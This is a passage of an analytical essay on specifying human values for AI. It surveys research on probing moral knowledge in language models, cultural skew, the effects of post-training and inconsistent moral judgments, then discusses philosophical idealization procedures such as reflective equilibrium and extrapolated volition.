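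Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds the results, and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights using labelled examples. A weighted sum is too simple to compute much about morality by itself, so a probe that does well on new examples must be using something the model has already computed.

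In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied probes to a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, at many points during its pretraining. The probes had to tell apart the sentences in 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy was 58.6% before training, when the model's parameters were random, 73.1% after 1,000 training steps, and 94.2% after 4,000. Pretraining clearly raised accuracy, but the task was easy. "Betrayed" expresses blame wherever it appears, and a classifier that only counts words scored 86%.

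Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs, in which the act stays the same and a milder word changes its moral standing. For example, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Each pair changed the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. A probe trained on three of these kinds and tested on the fourth was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for word counting and about 55% for the untrained model. This is better evidence than the first result because the probe had hardly seen the words that signaled the moral difference in the test sentences during training.

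The probe needed at most 150 labelled pairs, or 150 bits of labels. But the sentences take many more bits to write down, and someone had to choose them, so counting only the labels understates how much information the researchers supplied.

### Pleasantness as a single direction

The best-known early result, from *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), used almost no label information. Schramowski and colleagues had reported a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early Google language model, in 2022, and Freire, Tan and colleagues looked for something similar in newer models. They mainly studied OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which turns a text into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, so that other programs can compare texts by meaning.

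Each embedding is a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. The leading principal component is the direction in which a collection of points is most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Finding these directions requires no labels. Freire and colleagues computed them for the scenarios in the ETHICS utilitarianism task, then ranked the scenarios by their position along the leading component alone. They used labels only to decide which end of the line was pleasant and where to put the threshold between the two answers.

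This ranking was right for 73.9% of new pairs. BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the task's labelled examples, scored 74.6%. Freire and colleagues had about 14,000 labelled pairs available for training, but choosing between the two ends of a line requires only one bit of information, so a few pairs would probably have been enough.

They tried five ways of presenting a scenario, including "How pleasant is the following scenario?" and an unfinished comparison ending in "is more pleasant than". The 73.9% came from the scenario with no added words. The wording did matter for other models. In an earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) reported that a prompt that worked better for one model could work worse for another.

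The effect of scale depended on the number of components. With 300 components, accuracy never fell as models in the same family got larger, and the best result was 81.84%. With only the leading component, a larger model sometimes did worse. Larger models thus seem to contain more of the relevant information, but it doesn't always lie along the direction of greatest spread. Using 300 components also requires setting 300 weights, which takes many more labels than choosing one end of the leading component.

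The comparison with BERT-large makes the result look stronger than it is. A method that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order scored 67.9% after training on the labels, only six points below the single component. BERT-large itself fell to 49.1%, about chance, on a harder test set that Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered to remove superficial cues. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of texts also helped. In a collection of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, pleasantness is likely to be one of the main ways the texts differ.

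A more basic objection is that the task tests a very simple picture of what is good. Someone can know that a sour apple is nicer than detergent without knowing much about human values. People also care about honesty, fairness and what happens to others, and sometimes choose the less pleasant option as a result. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model they had fine-tuned on this task rated "Everyone on Earth died" above being in a severe car accident, and winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. Freire and colleagues accept that the task gives a narrow view of well-being, but their result does show that a pretrained model can contain a usable scale of pleasantness that nobody trained it to have.

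### Verdicts without human labels

More recent work has covered more of morality and used no human labels except to score the results. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) gave four base models a list of moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice. An algorithm then searched for a set of true-or-false answers in which the model could easily predict each answer from the others, while removing contradictions.

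Every model's answers were at least 81% accurate on 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. Yet Llama-3.1-8B had done barely better than chance when asked about the claims directly. The model evidently already contained the information, but the direct question did not elicit it.

The results on ETHICS varied by subject. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search raised accuracy on commonsense morality from 65% to 86%, and on duties and justice from about 58% to 80%. Accuracy on utilitarianism rose only from 52% to 60%, below the word-averaging method, which used labels. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 82%.

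Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people. That explanation does not fit the task well, since each question is only about how pleasant something is for one person. The wording may have partly contributed to the low scores. The question in their example prompt is which statement is "more useful", but the claim that follows is about which is "more pleasant". An afternoon of hide-and-seek that tires a little brother out for his nap may be more useful but less pleasant than one that makes him giggle.

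### Kinds of moral concern

A model might tell good from bad without distinguishing cruelty from disloyalty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such distinctions, using a psychological theory that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and averaged a model's activations on each set. They then subtracted the average for a contrasting set, such as breaches of mere convention, to get a direction for each foundation. Finally, they checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than other posts.

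This worked for all five foundations in all seven base models, but the differences were modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at whichever layer separated the posts best. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Everyday posts are evidently much harder to sort than pairs of sentences written for an experiment.

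Yu and colleagues also compared each base model with its post-trained version. Post-training made care easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B and made all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models already had these directions, which supports the suspicion that most of GPT-4's moral content came from pretraining and that post-training mainly adjusted it.

Finer distinctions have been harder to recover. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict people's ratings of moral content on ten dimensions at once. The best linear probe explained 26% of the variation in the ratings overall and 34% for harm, the easiest dimension to predict. A probe that does poorly, like a prompt that fails, doesn't show that the distinctions are hard to recover, because another method might recover them easily.

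Apparent moral knowledge may also be something more general. Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They gave 14 models a description of a bad act, such as mocking a crying child, but replaced one head's output with its output for a good act, such as comforting the child. They measured how much that head mattered by how much the verdict changed. In each model, they picked ten heads that seemed specific to morality, then tested them on new pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence.

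The ten heads mattered about as much for these as for morality, so they seem to handle evaluation of every kind. With the word "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs, and without it 0.90 times. The heads do contribute to moral verdicts, since removing them eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts in ETHICS, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

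A probe trained on moral examples might therefore respond to disapproval in general, and score avoiding the host at a party as a moral failing. Correcting this should take little extra information. When Liga and colleagues had the models complete a sentence about which standard applied, the models' top choice matched the human annotators' 81 to 92% of the time.

### The same verdict for different reasons

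All of these tests compare verdicts, but two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and had three people and seven post-trained models judge each one. For three of the parts, the people and the models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

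The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict in 88.3 to 88.9% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another. Agreement on reasons was much lower. For commonsense morality and duties, judges could choose several principles from a list of ten, including harm, truthfulness and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose.

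| Overlap in chosen principles | Between people | Between people and models | Among the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The overlap between people and models is low, but not much lower than the overlap between people. Most of the mismatch therefore arises because people also disagree about reasons, and an act can be wrong in several ways at once. The models also differed from people in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, people most often classified the excuse as irrelevant (37.9% of the time), whereas the leading models most often classified it as morally wrong (57.0%).

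In one case, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, presumably because the toll applies to stolen cars too, while all the models called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft.

If the driver had borrowed the car, people who found the excuse irrelevant would still reject it, because the driver of a borrowed car owes the toll too. People who had rejected it only because stealing is wrong would no longer have a reason to. The two groups' verdicts would therefore differ on this case, although they matched on the original one.

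The study is limited as evidence about pretrained models because all seven models it tested were post-trained. The reasons a model states also may not be what produced its verdict, and the five human judges had a broadly Central European background. But the problem the study raises applies at least as strongly to probes, which give a verdict without any reason.

The reasons behind moral judgments matter for idealized values because many idealization procedures work on those reasons. Learning that a lobster feels pain will change the minds of people who thought boiling it alive was fine because it felt nothing, but not of people who thought it was fine because animals don't count. A table of present verdicts can't distinguish the two groups, so an easy way of producing the table may leave out information that the procedure needs.

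### Clear cases and contested ones

Described morality is easy to elicit when the case is clear-cut, the description is in ordinary English, and the question is only whether people approve. A short prompt, a probe with 150 labelled pairs, or a search with no human labels can then recover most of the verdicts.

There is much less evidence about contested cases. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters were split, and tested whether their fine-tuned models were less confident about these than about clear cases. The best model's confidence scored 69% at separating the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing, and two other models scored 56% and 58%. Those models are from 2020, and current ones may do better, but high accuracy on clear cases does not show that a model can also identify the cases people disagree about.

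Moral dilemmas raise a similar problem. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The probes averaged 94.2% accuracy, with only 20 dilemmas per pair of conflicting concerns. They detected that care conflicted with authority, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether the model could predict what people think the nurse should have done.

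Idealized values may differ from described ones on clear cases as well as contested ones, because even a verdict with 95% agreement can rest on a factual mistake.

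## Finding out whose morality the model holds

Whose judgment a model has learned matters mainly on contested cases, where "what people think is good" doesn't pick out one answer. To specify described morality in these cases, a developer has to know how the model combines many people's views into one reply, whose views it gives more weight, and whether its replies are consistent with one another.

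### Averaging

Suppose that, of the people who write about the woman with dementia, 60% would tell her that her husband is out and 40% would tell her that he is dead. A pretrained model that has learned this well gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The answer a user sees depends on how the program chooses between them. If it draws at random, a thousand runs produce about 600 kind lies and 400 truths. If it always takes the most likely answer, a setting researchers often use to make results repeatable, all thousand runs produce the kind lie. The same would happen if the split were 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so nobody can infer the split from the verdict.

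Taking the most likely answer can also produce a combination of views that nobody holds. Suppose three people are asked whether lobsters can suffer and whether it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a meal. A vegetarian says yes to both. A chef agrees that lobsters can suffer but sees nothing wrong with making an animal suffer for a meal. A student thinks doing so is wrong but believes that lobsters can't suffer.

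| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | yes | yes | yes |
| Chef | yes | no | no |
| Student | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three people are consistent, yet the majority accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A model that had learned these three people's views perfectly would give "yes" a probability of two thirds for p, two thirds for q, and one third for "p and q". Those probabilities describe the group exactly. The contradiction appears only when the program turns each probability into a verdict, so contradictory answers don't prove that the model is faulty or that the people are inconsistent.

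The majority row is also a poor starting point for idealization. Suppose all three people learn that lobsters do suffer. The student now accepts "p and q", so the majority answer to that question changes from no to yes. Someone who had only the majority row would miss this change, because the majority already accepted that lobsters suffer and the news would seem to change nothing.

A developer can avoid averaging by naming the group whose views the model should give. Picking one of k groups from an agreed list takes log₂ k bits, which is 1.6 bits for the three people in the table, 3.6 for a dozen countries and 33 for everyone alive. Writing "answer as a Kenyan would" takes more bits, but still very few. This works only if the model can represent each group's views accurately. If the model has no information about a group, somebody has to supply its answers one by one.

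Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested how well models represent such groups using the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. A model read a description of a real respondent, about 60 words long, that covered age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, then predicted that person's answer to a question. Ziaei did this for 10,000 pairs of respondents and questions from twelve countries, and divided the spread of the predicted answers (their standard deviation) by the spread of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the predicted answers for Kenyans, for example, vary as much as real Kenyans' answers do.

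The most accurate model, which Ziaei had fine-tuned on other questions from the survey, had a ratio of 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria. One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, but the real average in Kenya was 3.44. Most people would be glad that an assistant does not think wife-beating is sometimes justifiable, but an accurate record of what Kenyans told the survey has to include that view.

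Some loss of spread is unavoidable in this test because sixty words can't determine what a person thinks. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor making one best guess per respondent would keep only about 31% of the spread. The predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that. Sampling answers from the fine-tuned model's probabilities changed only 3.7% of its predictions, so the probabilities themselves had become one-sided.

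A different prompt can sometimes recover the spread of answers. GPT-4o also predicted 1 for every respondent on the question about wife-beating. When Ziaei asked it to state the distribution of answers and then drew from that distribution, the spread returned, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Some loss of accuracy is normal with this method. If opinion is split 60 to 40, always guessing the majority view is right 60% of the time, while drawing at random from the true split is right only 52% of the time. Scoring models on how often they match individuals therefore favours models that ignore minority views.

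### Cultural skew

Before 2025, researchers mostly looked for cultural skew by giving models survey questions and checking which countries' average answers came closest. Tao and colleagues did this in 2024 with five OpenAI models, which landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a standard map of the world's values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models, some of them Chinese. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, landed in the half of the map where people value self-expression over material security.

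But making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on this map, about as far as some countries are from each other. The general Western lean seems real, since it appeared in models from several countries, but a claim that a model is closest to a particular country, such as Denmark, deserves much less trust.

Multiple-choice surveys show little about how a model handles values expressed in a text it is given. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2021 study of this using the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text was 93% English. The researchers, who had ties to ten countries, picked laws, speeches and works of philosophy that expressed clear values. They had GPT-3 summarize each text at least six times, then discussed whether the summaries preserved those values.

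One text was an Australian law that makes owning a gun a privilege, subject to public safety. Four of the six summaries kept that idea reasonably well. Another warned that the government would eventually take away every gun, called this "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged readers to contact their representatives. In another text, the French feminist philosopher Simone de Beauvoir mocks the man who wants a woman to resist him before she gives in. Only three of nine summaries preserved her criticism, and one turned it into the claim that women are attracted to dangerous men. Of 20 summaries of a speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees to Germany, six were faithful, while others argued for limiting immigration. Summaries of declarations by the United Nations and its cultural agency UNESCO preserved the original values better, perhaps because the declarations were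 written to suit many countries.

The examples are vivid but weak as measurements. Johnson and colleagues chose texts that were likely to conflict with mainstream American values, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 would have distorted an American text. OpenAI was also changing the model during the tests. Some of the errors may come from poor reading rather than American morality, since a model that misses irony will misread de Beauvoir whatever its values. Calls to limit immigration are common in German writing too. The gun summary is the most convincing case, because it reads like an American campaign leaflet and nothing in the law suggests one, but GPT-3 produced it only once in six attempts. Still, the model sometimes returned to a more familiar view even though the prompt contained the Australian one in full.

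More recent models have a different problem with stories. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Wu and Piper (2026) studied whether the lesson readers draw from a story depends on their culture. One reader of the fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, while another may conclude that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, which gave 588 human morals. The models wrote theirs while playing a native speaker from the country in question.

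Wu and Piper then measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to the human morals than the human morals were to one another. This would be expected of answers near the middle of human opinion, because the centre of a scattered group is closer to most members than they are to each other. But across languages, the two models' morals were much more alike than people's. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. The models also favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence over less popular ones such as power and pleasure.

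Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even to those from their own culture. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore not notice that variety is missing, and may reward answers that lack it. Human morals differed little between cultures, however. Those written by two people in the same language were only slightly more alike than those written in different languages (0.43 against 0.42 on the similarity scale), and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the variety the models failed to reproduce was therefore between individuals, and naming a country would not restore it.

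The values a model expresses can also change with the language of the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares 309,815 conversations, spread evenly over three versions of the company's Claude model and 20 languages, in which users gave Claude a subjective task. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values each of its replies expressed, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales, such as warmth against rigour. They adjusted for the topic, the task and the values the user expressed.

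Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different opinions of its quality. Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential, while Opus 4.7 was more cautious and more likely to challenge the user. The differences between versions were small compared with those between conversations, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the four scales together captured only 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

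These results don't conflict with the story study, because that study concerned the lesson a model draws, while Anthropic's scales mostly describe the model's manner towards the user. A model could recommend the same thing in every language and be more polite about it in Hindi. Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have different norms of conversation. Neither study alone can establish how much a model's values ought to vary.

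If the model leans towards one culture by default, specifying any other culture's views takes at least a label. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested how well such labels work. It compared 840 replies from three leading models to personal dilemmas, set in ten countries, with data from the World Values Survey. On average the replies were more individualist than the people of the country, with the largest gap for Nigeria. Stating the country had a large effect on all three models. Changing the language had a less consistent effect. It made Claude's replies less individualist and Gemini's more so, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's.

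Japan was the exception. The models' replies were less individualist than those of Japanese people in current surveys, apparently because the models followed a traditional stereotype of the country. The label "Japan" takes only a few bits to specify, and it did change the replies, but it evoked an outdated picture. Correcting this requires more information about what Japanese people now think.

### What comes from pretraining and what post-training changes

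Most of the models in these studies had been through post-training, so their answers alone can't show what a pretrained model has learned. GPT-3's summaries are evidence that pretraining alone can produce a skew. Further evidence comes from reward models, which developers use in post-training to score a model's answers. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers.

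*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to language about what psychologists call "agency" (competence and getting things done), while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to language about "communion" (warmth and connection with others). The difference remained when both were trained in the same way on the same human choices, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models. Even if developers collect preferences from a carefully balanced group of people, the result may therefore still depend on which pretrained model they started with.

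Ziaei tracked one model's survey answers through its post-training. The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a spread ratio of 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to instructions.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread ratio, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
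| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final model | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread and barely improved accuracy. It also created a difference between Western countries and the rest that was absent in the base model. At least in this family of models, much of the narrowing came from post-training rather than the pretraining text.

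Some of the base model's wide spread must be noise, though, rather than accurate knowledge of each country. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, slightly more often than the base model was. As a whole, the base model's answers were closer to the real distribution than those of any post-trained model in the study, but only slightly closer than the best of them.

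The direction post-training pushes a model depends on the examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular collections of instructions and answers, and asked them about immigration and other contested topics during training. Neither collection was assembled to teach a view on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI chatbot, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

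Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference training usually changed these stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. There were exceptions, including one method that raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

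Post-training can also weaken a value it doesn't address. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with models given extra training to instil compassion for animals. Further training on helpfulness weakened that compassion, while training on programming preserved it. This held across two datasets, two training methods and every language tested.

Together with the finding by Yu and colleagues that base models already distinguish several kinds of moral concern, this suggests, roughly, that pretraining supplies the range of moral views and gives some of them more weight. Post-training then seems to select from that range, usually narrowing it, and to add the preferences of whoever wrote the examples. A developer who wants to know what a model holds about Nigerian or Japanese morality should therefore test the base model as well as the assistant. It is less clear whether post-training destroys the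 minority views or only makes them harder to elicit. GPT-4o's recovery on the wife-beating question suggests that they are only harder to elicit, but this evidence comes from one question and one model.

Anthropic does not know which stage of training caused the differences between languages in Claude. Some languages have much less training data, so character training may work less well in them. Claude may also learn a more formal manner in languages whose training data is mostly professional writing.

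### Inconsistency

Even a model that represented a single group could contradict itself. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, August 2026) tested whether a model's moral judgments stay consistent when only the framing of a situation changes. One of its four scenarios is close to the dementia case. A dying woman wakes every morning in terror and asks for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. In another scenario, a hospital director must choose between a care wing for ten dying children and a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. The other two concern library funding and an employee who has repeatedly broken company policy but is sorry.

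For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts that emphasized duties, three that emphasized outcomes and three that emphasized character. They gave all 36 prompts to three fairly small post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Human annotators and software agents based on Gemini translated the 108 replies into formal logic, with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers then compared pairs of replies from the same model, scenario and type of prompt, and counted the pairs that conflicted.

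The paper's headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the dementia scenario with prompts about duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. Prompts about duty produced nine of these conflicts, prompts about outcomes seven, and prompts about character three.

Even 18% may be too high, because some of the conflicts look doubtful. In the dementia case, one reply from Llama made the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and another on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers counted this as a conflict because the two conditions are not equivalent, but a sensible person could accept both. In the library case, a reply called funding the smaller branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". The translation turned this into an obligation, which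 conflicted with a reply that allowed the money to go elsewhere.

The prompts also used loaded wording. One described the lie as a violation of "the universal duty to always tell the truth", and another described telling the truth as "rigid adherence to a rule". A judgment that changes with such wording is unstable, but people's judgments change too, and the study did not test people for comparison. Comparing pairs could also have missed subtler shifts of emphasis, in which case the true rate of inconsistency would be higher.

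Simpler tests give clearer evidence. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that models' choices in moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a sensitivity that no moral view could justify. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10, with 29 variants of the prompt. It gave its most common answer to only four of them. But the answers were mostly close together, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the model's general position was stable even though its exact answer varied.

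Such instability makes a description longer without making it more informative. Suppose that a change of wording reverses each of 1,000 verdicts with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Recording which verdicts it reversed takes about 469 bits, none of them about anybody's values. The developer can avoid needing that record by using a short program that asks each question in 20 different wordings and keeps the most common answer. This takes 20 times as much computation and can't remove an error that all 20 wordings share.

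Contradictions among people's actual beliefs won't average out in this way. If someone accepted that lobsters suffer and that causing suffering for a meal is wrong, but denied that both were true, they could restore consistency by changing any one of the three answers. Recording which one they changed takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For a thousand unrelated contradictions of this kind, settled one by one, it would take about 1,585 bits.

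A single rule could settle them all. "Keep the separate claims and accept what follows from them" leads this person to condemn boiling lobsters alive. The opposite result follows from "Keep the verdict and give up one of the claims behind it", though this rule also needs a further rule for choosing which claim to give up. The two rules take nearly the same number of bits, so description length gives no reason to prefer either.

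### What a short instruction can correct

A short instruction is enough when the model has the right information but does something else by default. If it has learned that opinion is split 60 to 40, the developer can ask for the percentages instead of a verdict. If it answers as an American but has also learned Kenyans' views accurately, the developer can ask for a Kenyan's answer. A rule for combining the views of different countries is also short. Listing a separate ten-bit weight for each of 200 countries would take only 2,000 bits, and "in proportion to population" is much shorter.

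An instruction of this kind cannot supply information the model lacks. If post-training has erased the differences among Nigerians, or the training text never recorded them, someone has to ask Nigerians about them.

In the remaining cases, there is no single target to point to. A perfect record of what people believe does not determine whether the woman with dementia should hear the truth when the public is divided, or which belief should go when beliefs contradict each other. Choosing between two answers takes only one bit, so the description length can be low even when the choice is hard. No amount of evidence about what people have written will supply that bit, because nobody has made the decision it records.

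Learning more facts would settle some of these disagreements, such as the student's with the vegetarian, but not the chef's.

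## Writing an idealized target down as a procedure

An argument might change the chef's mind, or a better understanding of how he came to hold his view, but a new fact would not. An idealization procedure has to specify which of these influences count, whose judgments it starts from, and when it stops. Philosophers were writing such procedures decades before anyone wanted to give one to a machine.

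### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of logic. They give up a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) applied the same idea to morality. He started from firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and tested general principles of justice against them. When a principle and a conviction conflicted, Rawls allowed either to change, because he considered even the firmest convictions only "provisional fixed points". He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and convictions match.

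*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, sets out the simplest version, narrow reflective equilibrium, as a recipe for one person:

1. Start with the person's moral judgments, general and particular, and the reasons for them.
2. Drop those that the person made in ignorance of the facts, while upset, with hesitation or with something to gain, and those that don't stay the same over time.
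3. Propose principles that account for the rest.
4. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise one of them.
5. Repeat step 4 until no conflict remains.

Step 4 of the recipe doesn't specify which of the two to revise. According to *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, the person should go by whatever seems most likely to be correct after due consideration. A computer that carried out the recipe on someone's behalf would therefore need a record of how sure the person is of each judgment and their reasons for it, which a table of yes-or-no verdicts doesn't include.

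Narrow equilibrium mostly makes a person's existing opinions consistent. A man who grew up believing that wives should obey their husbands could reach it and still believe that. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which the person also considers, ideally, every principle they might plausibly accept and every relevant argument. This leaves their starting judgments much more open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a version in which someone could end up converted to the views of Marx or Nietzsche.

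Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium after Rawls, added background theories to the judgments and principles, such as theories about psychology or the role of morality in society. All three have to fit together, and the theories need some support that doesn't come from the moral judgments they help to test. For example, someone might believe that nobody should be very badly off, and on that basis alone adopt the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. The theory can't then count as further evidence for that belief.

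Both versions stop when everything under consideration fits together. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, and he left open whether there is only one equilibrium even for a single person.

### Ideal observers and advisors

Other philosophers described an ideal judge instead of a course of reflection. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. According to EPFL Graph Search, a reference site run by a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine everything vividly, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth restricted the knowledge to nonmoral facts because it would be circular to define "right" using an observer who already knew what was right. The procedure's result is the observer's reaction, reached without any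 steps and without starting from any actual person's opinions. Anything distinctively human in that reaction has to come from the requirement that the observer be "otherwise normal".

Ideal advisor theories begin with a particular person. In the 1980s Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the real one to want. This can differ from what the idealized version wants for itself. For example, a fully informed tourist wouldn't need a guidebook, but would want the real tourist to read one. In 1989 David Lewis proposed that something is a value if people would want to want it once they had imagined it as fully as possible, and he allowed that different people might have different values. In 1994 Michael Smith expected fully rational people to converge. His account of full rationality includes making one's desires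 fit together into a justified whole, which is something like reflective equilibrium.

In a comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reader recalls the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfect advisor might find the real person's life so poor compared with its own that it would recommend death. The reader suggests allowing the advisor only the knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time and resources. This fix takes only a sentence to write, but someone first had to notice that the original description could lead to such a recommendation.

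### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal is closely related to both traditions. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* names reflective equilibrium and ideal advisor theories among its nearest antecedents. It takes a person's present way of making decisions and extends it in three directions:

- **Knowledge.** A friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. Someone who brings the lemonade has guessed what the friend would want if they knew what was there.
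- **Arguments considered.** A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization over time.
- **Self-understanding.** A woman campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she does it out of goodness. If she could see a printout of her own emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would drop the campaign. This direction also includes some extra self-control.

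The extrapolation starts from the mind a person has now. If someone took a pill that made them approve of murder, murder would still be wrong by this standard, because the standard extrapolates from their mind before the pill. Without this rule, the easiest way for a powerful AI to satisfy people might be to alter them.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the procedure to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further in one another's company. In one of the essay's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes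 that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

The AI learns this from a model of Fred's mind, since Fred has told everyone something else. A pretrained model has much poorer evidence, because its training data contains many confessions of hatred but nothing about what Fred is hiding. If idealized values depend on motives that people have never written about, specifying those values also requires information about people that the model lacks.

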